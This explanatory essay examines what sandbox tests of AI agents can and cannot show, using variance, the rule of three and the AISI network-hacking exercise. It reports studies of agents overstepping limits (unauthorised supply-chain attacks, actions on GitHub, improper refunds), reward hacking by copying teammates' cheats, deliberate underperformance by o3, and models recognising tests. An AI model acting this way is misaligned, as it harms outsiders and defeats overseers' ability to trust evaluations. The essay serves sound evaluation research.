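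An agent's score can also vary widely between runs of the same job. In the AgentSWE study, GPT-5.6 Sol did one job three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A company that tried it only once could have judged it either poor or excellent. Repeating a job is easy in a sandbox, but a real customer returns a pair of shoes only once.

Failures in a sandbox are also harmless. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. In a test, such an error changes a number in a copy of a database. Developers can also break a simulated payment system to see what an agent does.

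Real trials also have weaknesses. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, so even expert judgment is a noisy measure. Expert review is also expensive, and METR covered only 3 of the 12 projects in the test. Caban, one of the harsher critics, accepts that simulated users are a sensible choice because real people are slow and expensive. METR likewise says that benchmarks are useful as one piece of evidence, but not as the deciding one.

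These are good reasons to run tests in a sandbox, but they don't justify using the score to predict how an agent will do outside it. Even a ranking from a fair comparison may not hold on other tasks, as SWE-2 fell from third place to last when the tasks changed.

### Narrowing the gap

A fairly small number of real trials can show where a simulator tends to be wrong. Zhan and colleagues used theirs to estimate the risk that a trial would fail after the simulator had passed it:

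```
estimated risk = (failures + 0.5) / (trials + 1)
```

With 42 failures in 240 trials, the estimate is 17.6%. With no failures, it is 0.2% rather than zero, because a clean record doesn't prove that failure is impossible. Each kind of check has its own estimate, because a light that is slow to go off may still be reliable once it settles.

They then kept these estimates unchanged and tested them on a new arrangement, in which a door sensor controlled a lamp. The passes they checked came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices. Over eleven sessions and 132 trials, their forecasts were better every time than forecasts that ignored what was being checked. However, a simple table of each device's usual delays did better still in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. The method measures a simulator's errors, but they tested it in only one home and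 it doesn't provide a correction that works everywhere, so another home would need its own trials.

Researchers can adjust simulated customers in a similar way. Those in Seshadri and colleagues' study used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. Telling them to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups they had represented worst.

Varying the conditions of a test helps cover cases it would otherwise leave out. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest adding typing errors, other languages, tools with misleading names, timeouts and hidden fees, much as robot builders vary the friction in a simulator. In both cases, the variation has to include whatever differs in real use. Adding more examples of the same kind may achieve little. When AgentSWE builders received two example cases instead of none, their average scores on two jobs rose by about 30 points. Two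 further examples did not change the score on one job and halved it on the other, although with only three attempts each, some of that could be chance.

Reading the logs is often cheaper than running more tests, and it can reveal things that a pass rate can't. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which behaviour to look for, making sure the logs are complete, and checking how often the behaviour occurs in successes as well as failures. Agents produce too much text for people to read it all, so a language model usually reads most of it. The model can make mistakes, so people need to check a sample of its judgments.

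In 13 of the 25 sound τ-Bench airline tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. If an airline's customers learned that persistence works, it would grant more improper refunds with GPT-4 Turbo than with Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite the models' similar scores.

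## What simulated safety tests can and cannot show

An airline can afford a few improper refunds, but developers and governments also use sandbox tests to help decide whether a new model is safe to release, where a mistake could do far more harm. They need to know whether the model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network, and whether it will behave well once the public is using it.

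Sandboxes are much better at showing what a model can do than how it will behave in other situations. If a model breaks into a simulated network even once, it can break into that network under those conditions, as long as it didn't cheat by looking up the answer or altering the grading. But a model that behaves well throughout a test may still behave badly in a situation the test left out. Similarly, a driving examiner who watches a learner park knows that the learner can park, but forty minutes of keeping to the speed limit is poor evidence of how the learner will drive late at night with friends in the car.

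Failing an ability test is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it may just have needed more time or better tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, gives an example. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

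### How much a clean record rules out

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how much a clean record proves. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fixed share p of cases, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n
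```

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them used a model once a week, that rate would produce 2.1 million failures a week. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

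The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, and the true rate could be zero. After 240 clean trials, that limit is 1.25%. Zhan and colleagues' formula for smart-home devices put the risk at 0.2% for the same record, but that figure was a best guess, not an upper limit.

Trials often aren't independent, either. Running 50 scenarios 20 times each gives 1,000 trials, but if the model does much the same thing in every run of a scenario, they provide little more evidence than 50 trials would, and the limit is then about 6%.

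Most importantly, the limit applies only if real use resembles the test. No number of clean trials puts a limit on failures in situations the test never includes. For example, KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents put no limit on its losses to the ring trick.

### Breaking into a simulated company

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest hacking exercise so far. The models had to break into Zero Energy, the simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In April the institute had reported the first model to complete an easier exercise, an attack on a small, weakly defended network whose builders had planted a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had stronger security and no planted way in.

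Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

Twelve runs are plenty to support a claim about ability. The exact form of the rule of three puts GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence. Twelve runs would be nearly useless for a claim about conduct, because by the same calculation a model that behaved well in all twelve could still misbehave up to 22% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weak evidence. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that, according to the institute, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to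 work with or different instructions.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect started partly inside the network.

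These conditions are good reasons not to assume the models could do the same to a well-guarded company. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a long time to spot something odd. The exercise didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage. Because of the setup error, it also can't show how often they would have got in from outside.

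Other features of the exercise may have made it harder than attacking some real companies. The institute followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design, and plenty of real companies are less careful. The network had no staff for an attacker to fool, and its small size gave the models fewer possible ways in, though it also made the network easier to navigate. Thesis9 quotes the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Attempts are also cheap enough to repeat. If real defences cut the success rate to 5%, twenty independent attempts at $168 each would cost $3,360 and have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

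Tests on real products suggest that the models' ability isn't limited to simulated networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

Reports of real attacks are harder to interpret. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to easily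 available hacking software and cheap models to run it.

Those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, whereas the institute's exercise tested whether models could find their own way through a fairly secure network. So the attacks neither confirm nor contradict the exercise's result. The exercise is strong evidence that these models can take over a network like this one when they start with some access and nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence about networks that people are guarding.

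### How the setting changes conduct

Results about a model's conduct can depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts such findings with OpenAI's praise for Astra's care and respect for task boundaries.

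Both results can be right if the simulations put the model in different situations. Even a perfect record on 54,000 tasks would show only that failures are rare on tasks like those.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) deliberately changed the setting by giving agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents that cheated wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

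When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted. Of the agents that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who had tested only single agents would have had little warning of this. If one agent in ten saw an accepted cheat, the overall rate would rise from 7% to about 16%.

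Even the result for lone agents depended on one sentence. When Vaid told them that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Rejecting cheats had only a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

The effect didn't appear in every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are more honest, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Although his experiments show how much a setting can change behavior, his percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in real work, because he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test.

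Teams can also behave worse than single agents when nobody cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one agent or a team of nine write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

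With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of the sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower than its single agents. Anyone who had tried only the news task would have concluded that teams were nearly as safe as single agents.

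In the sepsis task, each programmer in a team worked on one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient records, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and when they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in the news task, but it fits the idea that each agent left safety to the others.

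Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and give every agent a written safety specification.

These two studies are also simulations. No real patient went untreated, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. But both found bad conduct, which is much easier to demonstrate in a simulation than good conduct. They are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss problems, though we can learn little from them about how common those problems are in companies that use teams of agents.

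### When a model recognises a test

Safe behaviour in a test shows that an AI model can behave safely, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use if the model can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

The rule of three can show how much this could matter. In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise acts as it would in real use. Only the trials it doesn't recognise then tell the tester anything about its conduct. For 1,000 clean trials, the limits are:

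| Share of trials the model recognises | Informative trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

Testers can't easily find out which row applies to them. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. As Vaid notes, written reasoning can leave out the real causes of what a model does.

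A model could recognise every test and still behave just as well in real use. Recognising tests makes a clean test record less informative, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves badly in real use.

A model that recognizes a test can also distort measurements of its ability, because it may do badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, which expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and decided to "intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and only the log shows that it had considered this. But a model can't succeed at a task beyond its ability except by cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the simulated network would therefore count as evidence of ability even if the model knew that the network was a test.

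The evaluation gap is researchers' term for the difference between what tests show before release and what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues think reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

Some of the gap comes from tests that nobody has written. Caban cites an analysis in which researchers compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with the European Union's list of important model capabilities. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help, so even a perfect score on all of them would give no direct evidence about those abilities.

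### Learning from real use

Because tests before release leave much uncertain, developers can release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI gave the public a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter limits on hacking help and reserved a more permissive version for approved security professionals, whose use it monitors.

An early release can reveal failures that are too rare to show up reliably in a sandbox. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test with 1,000 trials has only about a 10% chance of catching a failure. An early release with 50,000 uses has a 99% chance of producing at least one under real conditions. But if the developer's monitoring detects only one failure in ten, the chance of learning about the problem drops to 39%.

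The first users in a staged release may also differ from later ones. Approved security professionals have little reason to attack a hospital, so months of good behaviour among them wouldn't show how the public would use the same model. Failures in a staged release also affect real people. That is acceptable when the failure is a clumsy email the user can correct, but for abilities as dangerous as helping people make weapons, developers have to test the model in a sandbox first, despite the weaknesses of sandbox tests.

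Monitoring is also necessary because safeguards sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and the test requests may be unusually deceptive. But it shows why a developer should look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations as well as judging each request separately. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

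When something goes wrong in a test, a public report lets other developers and testers learn from it. AISI published one after an agent took unauthorised actions on GitHub, a real platform for software developers, during a routine hacking test. The institute explained that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some safeguards, so it hadn't escaped from a sandbox. It still called the incident the clearest real-world case it had seen of the risks from a model acting autonomously and deceptively without being specifically prompted to. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. A test with live internet access can therefore harm outsiders, unlike a test in a properly isolated sandbox.

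One confirmed incident is enough to show that a kind of failure happens. Incident reports are much less useful for measuring how often it happens, because they omit failures nobody noticed and rarely include the number of uses that went well. A fall in reports could mean that models have become safer or that people have stopped looking. Companies may also prefer not to disclose failures, and Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

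The simplest remedy is to state the test conditions along with the result. It is fairer to say that GPT-6.2 Astra took over one simulated network in 12 out of 12 runs, with its safeguards off, no security team and some access from the start, than to say that it "can hack companies". The institute published these conditions, but other people still overstated the result. People spent five months building the network, and the model's fastest attack on it took five hours. According to Thesis9, some news coverage suggested that the model had done in five hours what took humans five months.

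Testers can also measure how much a condition matters. In the next version of Zero Energy, the institute plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside it. If the models succeed far less often from outside, the setup error made a large difference to the first result.
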